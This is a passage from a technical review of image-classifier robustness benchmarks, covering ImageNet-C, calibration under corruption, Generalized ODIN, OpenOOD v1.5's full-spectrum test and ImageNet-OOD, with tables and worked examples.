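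The corruptions also worked better than the same number of milder changes to geometry and brightness. When Wei and colleagues ranked the pictures by the corruptions, the riskiest 20% contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. When they ranked the pictures by the milder changes, the figures were 60% and 37%. Li and colleagues offer no comparable test of whether LAION-C predicts failures with a real camera.

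### Whether scores on ImageNet-C have saturated

Li and colleagues also describe scores on ImageNet-C as saturating, meaning strong models now score too similarly for the test to distinguish them. Part of the plateau they found may come from using 16 broad classes, which makes the test easier. A model that mistakes a golden retriever for a Labrador makes an error on the original ImageNet-C, but is marked correct when both are labeled "dog".

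Strong models still perform differently on the original 1,000 classes. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large pretrained models by using ImageNet images to train a simple classifier on top of each one.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

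The last column is probably mCE. If so, DINOv3 misclassifies roughly 15% of corrupted images, compared with 11.6% of clean ones, so the best model is close to the point where corruption hardly matters. But ImageNet-C still separates models with almost the same clean accuracy, such as PEcore and SigLIP 2, which differ by more than seven points on the benchmark.

Smaller models are still far from saturating ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Its accuracy was 55.0% on brightness but only 13.0% on Gaussian noise. The paper's method for adapting CLIP during testing raised the average only to 26.3%.

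Huang and colleagues don't state the severity, but it was almost certainly 5. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average accuracy of 24.5% for the same version of CLIP at severity 5, compared with 67.7% on clean images. In both studies CLIP had no training on ImageNet's labels. It picked the class whose name, in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", best matched the image. Rewording the phrase made little difference in the BATCLIP tests.

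These results count against a strong version of the exposure argument. CLIP learned from web images, yet at severity 5 it does only modestly better than an ordinary ResNet-50, which gets about 18% of the images right. Having some noisy images in its training data evidently didn't teach CLIP to handle heavy noise. The comparison isn't perfect, because the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's labels and was more accurate on clean images.

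CLIP does better under lighter corruption. According to *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. In the BATCLIP tests, CLIP had noticeable losses even at severity 1 for most corruptions. Whether CLIP counts as robust therefore depends heavily on which severities are averaged.

### Multimodal models that answer questions

*VLM-RobustBench* tests 11 newer multimodal models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 49 types of image alteration. Many of these come from ImageNet-C, but with newly chosen strengths.

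On MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, most mild alterations lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. But mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points on average, inverting the colours by 10.1, and turning the image upside down by 10.3. The most damaging alterations were strong elastic distortion and upsampling, which changes the image's resolution. The largest loss for any model was 34 points. Strongly darkening the image lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

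This pattern partly fits the exposure argument, since dark photographs are common on the web and elastically distorted ones are rare. *VLM-RobustBench* offers a different explanation, that these models process images in small patches and depend on the arrangement within and between them. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

The scores also depend on how much a model needs the image. On MMBench, the nine models in the main comparison answered about 88% of questions correctly with the clean image and about 41% with no image. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore divides each loss in accuracy by the accuracy the image had added. By this measure, the strongest upsampling removed about 66% of the image's contribution. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that relies more on reasoning, the image added only about 12 points, so even a severe corruption could not lower accuracy much. One small Qwen model did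 slightly better on average with altered images than with clean ones.

*VLM-RobustBench* also reports an mCE, but it replaces AlexNet as the reference model with the model that had the lowest clean accuracy. On MMBench the reference was Gemma-3-12B, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 62.9. This score can't be compared with an mCE on ImageNet-C because the reference model, task and corruptions are different.

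Small tests can make models seem more robust than the evidence supports. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2. On 100 images that both models had handled correctly, adding Gaussian blur of roughly severity 2 caused each to fail on three. That is too few failures to show that the models are equally robust, and the result covers only one mild corruption.

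## Ovadia et al. and Generalized ODIN: asking the model to signal that an image is corrupted

A classifier that misreads some foggy images is safer to use if the system also flags doubtful answers. The classifier's own confidence can serve as the warning if it drops when accuracy drops. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) tested whether this happens on the corruptions from ImageNet-C. The warning can also come from a separate score for unusual images, which *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen et al., 2020) developed.

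### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier's confidence is usually its maximum softmax probability (MSP). The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from this. Researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If bin $B_s$ contains $|B_s|$ of the $N$ images, then

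$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 200 | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 2 |
| 50% to 80% | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3 |
| Above 80% | 500 | 95% | 81% | 14 points | 7 |

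The ECE is 2 + 3 + 7, or 12%. Over all 1,000 images, average confidence (76.5%) exceeds accuracy (68.5%) by only 8 points, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE sums the absolute gaps, so they don't cancel.

A useless classifier can still have a perfect ECE. One that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1% is right 0.1% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). Zero is perfect, and the useless classifier scores 0.999. (Their printed formula also divides by the number of classes, but their published scores are too large for that.)

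### What Ovadia et al. compared

Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types at all five severities, which gave them 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Their plots include Gaussian blur, one of the benchmark's validation corruptions. They tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with these methods:

- Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. Researchers choose $T$ on clean images held out from training. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the top class gets 88% with $T=1$ and 73% with $T=2$. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too.
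- Dropout switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction 128 times and averages the results.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks that started training from different random weights.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and averages predictions over random draws.

They also tried versions of dropout and SVI that affect only the last layer. They did not get full SVI to work on ImageNet.

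The table shows the spread of ECE over the 80 corrupted sets. A quarter of the sets had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
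| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| SVI | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as severity rose, and the methods' ranking on clean images changed. Temperature scaling calibrated a network well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but ensembles overtook it as the corruption grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling beat the ensemble at the lower quartile and lost by seven points at the upper one. The ranking reversed even more sharply on handwritten digits, where SVI had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images but the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or shifted.

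Temperature scaling leaves a network overconfident on heavily corrupted images because the $T$ that corrects its overconfidence on clean images is too small for them. No single value would suit every corruption either. Nam and colleagues tested a fixed network on 15 corruptions in turn, and its calibration error rose and fell from one to the next.

Ensembles do better because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images. If three networks each give 90% to a different class, their average gives no class much more than a third. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage. Five networks provided most of the benefit, though all five must run on every image.

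Ovadia and colleagues also state that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling. In the table, dropout did have the lower ECE, meaning its confidence was closer to its accuracy. But its probabilities were worse overall on ImageNet, where its Brier score was higher at all three quartiles (0.754 against 0.726 at the median).

### Calibration in newer networks

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the validation ones. As severity rose, the three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin) became less well calibrated, as in Ovadia et al. (2019), but ECE fell for the three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA).

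The newer networks are underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of them but had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for the less accurate ViT. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which narrows the gap between them. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean images, and 70% accuracy and 68% confidence in fog. The gap shrinks from nine points to two because accuracy fell by sixteen points and confidence by only nine. A falling ECE therefore doesn't show that the network is better at detecting corruption.

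Temperature scaling is also risky, because it removes the initial underconfidence that protects a model from becoming overconfident on corrupted images. Scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images to 1.6%, but it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that calibration worsens under corruption regardless of method. That conclusion is thus too broad for current networks, but it still holds in many settings. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose with corruption, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect the improvement on ImageNet comes from pretraining on large amounts of similar data. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports that error rises steadily with severity on CIFAR-100-C for every method it tests, and that ordinary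 temperature scaling does especially badly on noise.

Good calibration under corruption doesn't guarantee good OOD detection. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) made ensembles more efficient by sharing everything across members except the normalisation layers and final classifiers. The shared ensemble stayed calibrated on corrupted images but was weaker at detecting OOD inputs.

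### How Generalized ODIN splits the score

Generalized ODIN builds on ODIN, a detector that adds two steps to the MSP baseline. ODIN divides the raw scores by a large temperature and changes the image's pixels slightly to raise the detection score. The pixel change tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The original ODIN needed examples of OOD images to choose its settings, but users rarely know in advance what those images will look like.

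Hsu and colleagues trace overconfidence to an assumption built into the softmax, that every image belongs to the training distribution. Let $d_{in}$ mean that it does. The classifier's probability for class $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

For a strange image, the numerator and denominator may both be small. If the probability that the image is in-distribution and shows a dog is 0.09, and the probability that it is in-distribution is 0.10, the classifier assigns "dog" 90% confidence. The numerator, 0.09, would have been a much better warning that the image is strange.

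They therefore built a network whose raw score for each class is also a fraction:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how well the image's features match class $i$, for example by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. $g(x)$ is a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole image. The network trains on ordinary class labels. For detection, the system skips the division by $g(x)$ and uses the largest $h_i(x)$ as the score.

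Suppose there are two classes. A typical image has matches of 0.8 and 0.2 with $g=0.15$, and an odd one has matches of 0.3 and 0.1 with $g=0.05$. Dividing the matches by $g$ puts the top class ahead by 4 in both cases, so the softmax gives it 98% for either image. The largest match is 0.8 for the typical image and only 0.3 for the odd one, so a detector can use it to tell them apart.

Mathematically, $g$ is a temperature that the network computes separately for each image, and nothing in the training forces it to become the probability that the image is in-distribution. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the design encourages the split but does not guarantee it.

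Generalized ODIN also chooses the size of the pixel change without OOD examples. The original ODIN tried 21 sizes on a mixture of familiar and OOD images, and repeated the search for every OOD dataset. Generalized ODIN tries six sizes on familiar images alone, without needing their class labels, and keeps the one that raises their total score the most. This assumes that a change which strongly raises familiar images' scores will raise other images' scores less.

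### Which images counted as out-of-distribution

Hsu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their OOD images came from TinyImageNet, the scene collections LSUN and iSUN, SVHN and random noise. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and used resized TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD images, Generalized ODIN reached an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 76.4% for the MSP.

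ImageNet-C was not among the datasets. The results do list "Imagenet(c)", but the letter stands for cropped TinyImageNet images.

The covariate-shifted images came from DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes and counted everything else as OOD, including sketches of the same classes. The table shows the AUROC for separating each OOD set from photographs of the training classes.

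| Images counted as OOD | MSP | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of training classes | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of training classes | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| Quick drawings of new classes | 80.5% | 97.4% |

Generalized ODIN was better than plain MSP at detecting a change of style, but worse when only the classes were new. Hsu and colleagues overlook this result when they describe the method as the best performer on DomainNet.

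The scoring in Generalized ODIN also doesn't quite match the paper's stated aim, which is for a system to reject low-confidence predictions on known classes in a new style. The AUROC penalises a detector for accepting any sketch of a training class, even one that the classifier labels correctly.

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), a group that includes all four Generalized ODIN researchers, applied the same approach to the benchmark's corruptions in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-10-C as the OOD set, the AUROC was 70.6% for the MSP, 75.8% for Generalized ODIN and 78.0% for a new version that also uses the length of the feature vector. Generalized ODIN reached 92.3% on the new classes in CIFAR-100, so its weakness on new classes in DomainNet isn't universal.

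Mild corruption is hard to detect even for a system designed for the purpose. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, trained a model to learn which fine detail normally accompanies the coarse content of an image. On a 200-class version of ImageNet-C, its AUROC was 64.2% at severity 1 and 80.0% at severity 5. The model needs no classifier, so it can't account for whether a corruption would cause a wrong label.

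### Whether a system should flag corrupted images

The case for flagging corrupted images is that corruption makes a model's answers less reliable. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes this argument to a minority of researchers, while most reserve the term "OOD" for new classes. The argument is strongest where mistakes are serious. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count photographs of skin lesions as OOD if they contain ink marks or colour charts, because these make classifiers less accurate and aren't noted in the images' records. Viviers and colleagues add that a change in image quality can indicate a failing sensor, which an operator would want to know about even if the labels were still correct.

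One objection to rejecting corrupted images is that a robust classifier gets many of them right, so rejecting those wastes its robustness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that users may want a model to handle noisy images instead of just flagging them, and that network designs and data augmentation are meant to keep predictions the same under such changes.

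In a hypothetical set of 1,000 foggy images, the classifier labels 700 correctly. A system could accept all the labels, flag every image for a person to check, or flag only the images with low-confidence labels. In this example, the confidence threshold flags 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones.

| Policy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Images to check |
|---|---|---|---|
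| Accept everything | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Flag every foggy image | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flag low confidence | 560 | 60 | 380 |

A perfect fog detector would produce the results in the second row and score an AUROC of 100% in a test that counts fog as OOD. It would prevent 300 errors but cause 700 unnecessary checks. If better training raised the number of correct labels to 900, the same detector would prevent only 100 errors and cause 900 unnecessary checks, but its AUROC would still be 100%.

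The best policy depends on how bad an error is compared with a check. With 700 correct labels, flagging every foggy image beats accepting everything if an error is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a check. Flagging by confidence is the best of the three policies when an error is between about 1.6 and 10.3 times as bad. Above that, flagging every foggy image is best. Errors may well be that serious in a medical clinic, but probably not in a photo library.

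The confidence policy works only if the classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A classifier that gave every foggy image a confidence of 70%, and labeled 70% of them correctly, would be perfectly calibrated on those images. An operator would learn that about 30% of the labels were wrong, but not which ones.

Detectors also miss some corrupted images, so a clinic that tried to reject every photograph with ink marks would still let some through. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods and found that most did worse on marks whose colour differed from the lesion's. One widely used detector had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

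Later benchmarks settle the question by definition, but their definitions differ. The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 requires a detector to accept all 1,000 foggy images, whereas failure detection, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) examine in *ImageNet-OOD*, requires it to flag only the 300 that the classifier mislabels.

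## OpenOOD v1.5: corrupted images that a detector must accept

OpenOOD v1.5 is a public suite of tests for OOD detectors, with an online leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare about 40 methods on the same images. Until then, researchers had mostly picked their own test sets, and some had tuned their detectors on their test images. The suite's full-spectrum test includes images from ImageNet-C, which a detector should accept as members of the known classes.

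### The standard ImageNet test

In the standard test, a detector must accept 45,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and flag images of anything outside the dataset's 1,000 classes. The images to flag come from five collections. Researchers can tune their detectors on the other 5,000 validation images and a separate set of 1,763 OOD images.

| Collection | Group | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 49,000 images from 980 other classes of ImageNet-21K |
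| NINCO | Near-OOD | 5,879 images, checked by hand to exclude the known classes |
| iNaturalist | Far-OOD | Plants |
| Textures | Far-OOD | Surface patterns |
| OpenImage-O | Far-OOD | Varied photographs |

Zhang and colleagues sorted these collections into "near" and "far" by how difficult they were for detectors, so low near-OOD scores are partly a result of the sorting. They did not sort by distance in meaning because ImageNet's classes are so diverse that the division would have been ambiguous. Each group's score is the unweighted average of its collections' AUROCs, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite being far smaller.

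No method did best in every test. Generalized ODIN, for example, clearly beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on far-OOD images when the known classes were those of CIFAR-100 (85.7% against 77.8%), but did worse than MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD images (70.8% against 76.0%).

### Where full-spectrum detection came from

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed that detectors should also accept covariate-shifted images of known classes. They objected that detection tests either left these images out or counted them as OOD, even though machine learning aims for models that generalise to them.

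In their experiment with digits, they trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and had detectors flag the letters in a similar-looking set called notMNIST. The MSP had an AUROC of 88.8%. When they added digits from two other sources, including photographed house numbers, to the images a detector should accept, the MSP's AUROC fell to 32.5%, so it usually ranked a letter as more familiar than a digit.

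A detector could pass the original test without using an image's content. Yang and colleagues built a score from the averages and spreads of the network's first-layer signals, which mostly reflect an image's style. This score reached 99.8% on the same letters.

They used this style score to correct another one. Let $p(x)$ measure how typical an image's final features are, which depends on both content and style, and let $p(x_n)$ measure how typical its style is. Their detection score is

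$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

An invented example shows the effect of the subtraction. Higher values mean more familiar.

| Image | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Foggy photograph of a dog | −15 | −9 | −6 |
| Clear photograph of a new animal | −14 | −4 | −10 |

The foggy dog has a lower $\log p(x)$ than the new animal. Subtracting the style term gives the two dogs equal scores and the new animal a lower one. The formula assumes that content and style are independent, which is doubtful for real photographs because an animal and its usual background tend to appear together. SEM still had a higher near-OOD AUROC than the MSP, at 88.5% versus 36.1% on digits and 75.7% versus 71.6% on CIFAR-10. OpenOOD v1.5 does not include SEM.

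In the CIFAR-10 test, a detector had to accept CIFAR-10-C and flag CIFAR-100-C, which has the same corruptions but different classes, so it could not tell the two apart by recognising corruption. OpenOOD v1.5 instead uses images of new classes with no added corruption, so a detector could in principle gain points by recognising a corruption and accepting the image for that reason.

### How much ImageNet-C counts

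The ImageNet version of the full-spectrum test keeps the five OOD collections. It expands the set of images that a detector must accept with images from ImageNet-C, the new photographs of ImageNet-V2 and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R.

| Images to accept | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 45,000 | 47.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 31.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 10,000 | 10.5% |
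| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10.5% |

Zhang and colleagues drew the 10,000 corrupted images evenly from the 75 pairs of corruption and severity. This keeps the equal weights of the 2019 benchmark, though it uses less than 0.3% of ImageNet-C. The tuning images contain no corruptions, which follows the 2019 rule that the test corruptions should be new to the model.

OpenOOD v1.5 drops most of the 2019 scoring. It does not divide by AlexNet's results, which also removes the uneven weights that AlexNet introduced. It gives no score for each corruption or for ImageNet-C as a whole. The comparison between the standard and full-spectrum tests resembles relative mCE, because it shows how much a detector's performance drops when the images change. It also has the same weakness, because a detector that scored images at random would show no drop.

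The pooled score is easy to take apart. Because an AUROC is a share of correctly ordered pairs, the score for the whole pool is a weighted average of the scores for its parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = 0.474\,A_{\text{original}} + 0.316\,A_{\text{R}} + 0.105\,A_{\text{C}} + 0.105\,A_{\text{V2}}$$

A gain of ten points on ImageNet-C therefore raises the pooled score by about one point, while the same gain on ImageNet-R raises it by three. Each corruption has about 667 images, or 0.7% of the pool, so even a complete failure on one corruption has little effect. If a detector with an AUROC of 76% on foggy images began ranking every foggy image below every image from a new class, its pooled score would drop by only half a point.

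The pooled score can thus show whether a detector handles this particular mixture of images, but not which corruptions cause problems, at what severity they start, or whether a detector with a good score handles corruption well.

### Results for ResNet-50

Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC when Zhang and colleagues added the shifted images. MOS lost the least. It trains the classifier with its classes sorted into groups, each with an extra "others" option, and flags an image that every group assigns to "others". The highest score came from using SHE on a network trained with AugMix's blended images. SHE stores a typical internal representation of each class and measures how closely a new image matches it.

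The last column below follows from the weights above. It gives the average AUROC for the 50,000 added images alone.

| Detector | Standard near-OOD | Full-spectrum near-OOD | Added images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 47% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 50% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 60% |
| MSP with AugMix | 77.49% | 63.14% | 50% |
| SHE with AugMix | – | 69.66% | – |

On the added images, the MSP did slightly worse than chance, so it was a little more likely to rank an image of a new class above a shifted image of a known class than the other way round. The pooled score is still modestly above chance, at 60.79%, because the original photographs make up nearly half of the pool.

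Corruption can't be the main cause of the MSP's 15-point drop. Even if its AUROC on ImageNet-C had fallen from 76% to zero, the pooled score would have dropped by only eight points. The rest must come from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, and probably mostly from ImageNet-R, whose renditions are more numerous and look less like ordinary photographs.

The same reasoning applies to AugMix, which raised SHE's score by 8.45 points. For ImageNet-C alone to produce that gain, the AUROC on corrupted images would have had to rise by 80 points. AugMix evidently helped SHE with other images as well, so we can learn little about corruptions from this gain. On the far-OOD collections, SHE's full-spectrum score barely changed, from 83.0% without AugMix to 83.1% with it.

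MOS had only a small drop, but it was less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on the original validation images (72.8% compared with 76.2%).

### Accepting images that the classifier gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a distorted picture of a dog something new, and that a detector shouldn't either. They also object that flagging shifted images wastes the classifier's robustness.

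The comparison with people holds only if the classifier, like the person, still recognises the dog, and usually it doesn't. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.18% on the original images to 54.35% on the full pool, so it labels only about 35% of the added images correctly. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all 95,000 images, including about 43,000 that the classifier labels incorrectly.

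The argument about waste is also weaker than it sounds for this network. Flagging all 50,000 added images would discard about 17,000 right answers and prevent about 33,000 wrong ones. This is better than accepting them all if an error is more than about 1.5 times as bad as having to check a flagged image. In the earlier example of foggy images, the threshold was 3.3 times.

It is reasonable to define OOD detection as the search for new classes, but a system then needs a separate signal for doubtful labels, and having one does not raise its full-spectrum score. The MSP tends to be low when the classifier is wrong, so some of the images that lower its full-spectrum score are probably ones a user would want flagged.

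Splitting the accepted images by whether the classifier was right would show how often this happens. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) makes this split in a study of 56 ResNet-50s and 21 detection methods, with ImageNet as the known data. It reports one AUROC for separating correctly classified images from OOD images and another for separating misclassified images from OOD images. The same split on the full-spectrum pool would distinguish justified rejections, where the classifier was wrong, from needless ones.

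Some researchers still want detectors to flag corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues criticise PyTorch-OOD, another software library for testing detectors, because detectors score better on its tests if they flag images from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. A later paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), also counts ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and the camera photographs of ImageNet-ES as shifts to detect.

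A detector that ranked clean images highest, corrupted images next and new classes last would get a perfect AUROC under both conventions, because each test compares only two groups at a time. The conventions conflict when someone has to set a single threshold and decide whether the detector should accept or reject corrupted images.

Two thresholds would allow three responses. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) goes further by trying to identify the kind of shift, because different shifts call for different remedies. A noisy image, for example, may only need denoising. For corrupted images, this seems more useful than either convention, provided that the system can tell the kinds of shift apart.

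### Full-spectrum tests in 2025 and 2026

Accepting corrupted images is easier to justify when the classifier is more accurate. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) combines three classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-50, CLIP matching images to class names, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features. It averages their class probabilities and flags an image if the average is spread over many classes. On the OpenOOD full-spectrum pool, the version with a large CLIP model was 74.3% accurate, twenty percentage points above the ResNet-50 alone.

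This, together with the combination's 83.0% accuracy on the original images, implies that it labels about two thirds of the added images correctly. Flagging all of them would then be worthwhile only if an error were at least about three times as bad as a check. Much of the improvement may come from ImageNet-R, since CLIP's training data contains many drawings and paintings.

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, used the same three shifted sets to test a method called OCO. It divides an image's features into six parts, predicts a class for each part, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images. It then scores the image in one of three ways, depending on whether the predicted classes agree, form a familiar combination or form a new one. For example, an ordinary classifier might confidently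 label a picture of a dog in the sea beside a shark as "dog", but OCO would count the parts showing sea and shark against it.

Dai and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 77.4% over the five OOD collections with DINOv2. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead average the near-OOD score and the far-OOD score, which gives the two difficult near-OOD collections half of the weight rather than two fifths. The table uses this second average for all results. The SCALE detector rescales the network's internal signals before computing its score.

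| Method | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Average | Accuracy on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 72.3% | 66.6% | 54.4% |
| SHE with AugMix | ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 83.1% | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| SCALE | ResNet-50 | – | – | 76.8% | 54.4% |
| COOkeD | ResNet-50 and large CLIP | – | – | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| OCO | DINOv2 | 62.9% | 87.1% | 75.0% | – |

Neither COOkeD nor OCO beats the older combination of SHE and AugMix on average, although both use more powerful pretrained networks. The choice of network still matters a great deal. In Dai and colleagues' tests, SCALE averaged only 64.2% on DINOv2, well below OCO. SSB-hard remained the most difficult dataset, and OCO's AUROC on it fell from 72.1% in the standard test to 58.3% in the full-spectrum test.

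COOkeD is probably the best of these systems to choose, even though SCALE has the higher AUROC. The two are almost equally good at ranking known classes above new ones. The more important difference, which AUROC doesn't measure, is that about 46% of the labels on the accepted side are wrong with SCALE's ResNet-50 and only 26% with COOkeD.

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) included shifted images of both known and new classes, restoring a feature that OpenOOD had dropped. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half and put closely related classes in different halves. For example, the dalmatian is a known class and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is a new one. They then split ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and the 10,000 images from ImageNet-C in the same way. A detector must accept the 5,380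 corrupted images of known classes and flag the other 4,620.

Nine detectors based on CLIP each lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points of AUROC when the shifted images were added to the original photographs. NegPrompt, which learns text descriptions of what does not belong to the known classes, performed best both with and without the shifted images. Its AUROC fell from 81.0% to 75.1%.

The detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90. So when both sides contain the same kinds of shift, a test on ordinary photographs may be enough to choose between detectors of this type, though not to predict how well they will do. Corrupted images again make up only about a tenth of each side, so this result doesn't show that the order would hold on corrupted images alone.

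Other researchers have kept the full-spectrum idea but replaced the images. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) requires detectors to accept photographs from ObjectNet, in subsets of 54 and 104 classes. These photographs have no simulated corruption and test tolerance of unusual views and backgrounds.

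## ImageNet-OOD: what detectors respond to

The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 pools corrupted images with artworks and ordinary photographs, so its score is a poor measure of how detectors respond to corruption. Yang and colleagues at Princeton University tested ImageNet-C separately in *ImageNet-OOD*. They collected images of new classes, chosen to look as much like ordinary ImageNet photographs as possible, and measured how well detectors separated them from corrupted images of known classes. All nine detectors had an AUROC between 39% and 56%, so they responded to corruption about as strongly as to a new class, or more strongly.

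### Problems with earlier collections

A detector can score well on a test of new classes by responding to some other difference between the images. If the known images are photographs of objects and the new ones are close-ups of surfaces, it can flag any picture without a clear object. Yang and colleagues see this problem in several of the collections that OpenOOD v1.5 uses. iNaturalist (plants) and Textures (patterns) each cover a narrow domain, and OpenImage-O comes from a different source than ImageNet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also note that far-OOD collections are easier partly because their images differ from the known ones in appearance as well as class.

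Some collections also contain known classes by mistake. ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, takes its images from ImageNet-21K classes outside the usual 1,000. One of these is "pastry dough", but "dough" is among the 1,000. A classifier that labels pastry dough as "dough" is right, yet the test counts accepting the image as an error. Other overlaps are harder to spot from the class names. In one collection, many images in the class "basin" look just like ImageNet's "lakeside".

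### How Yang and colleagues chose the new classes

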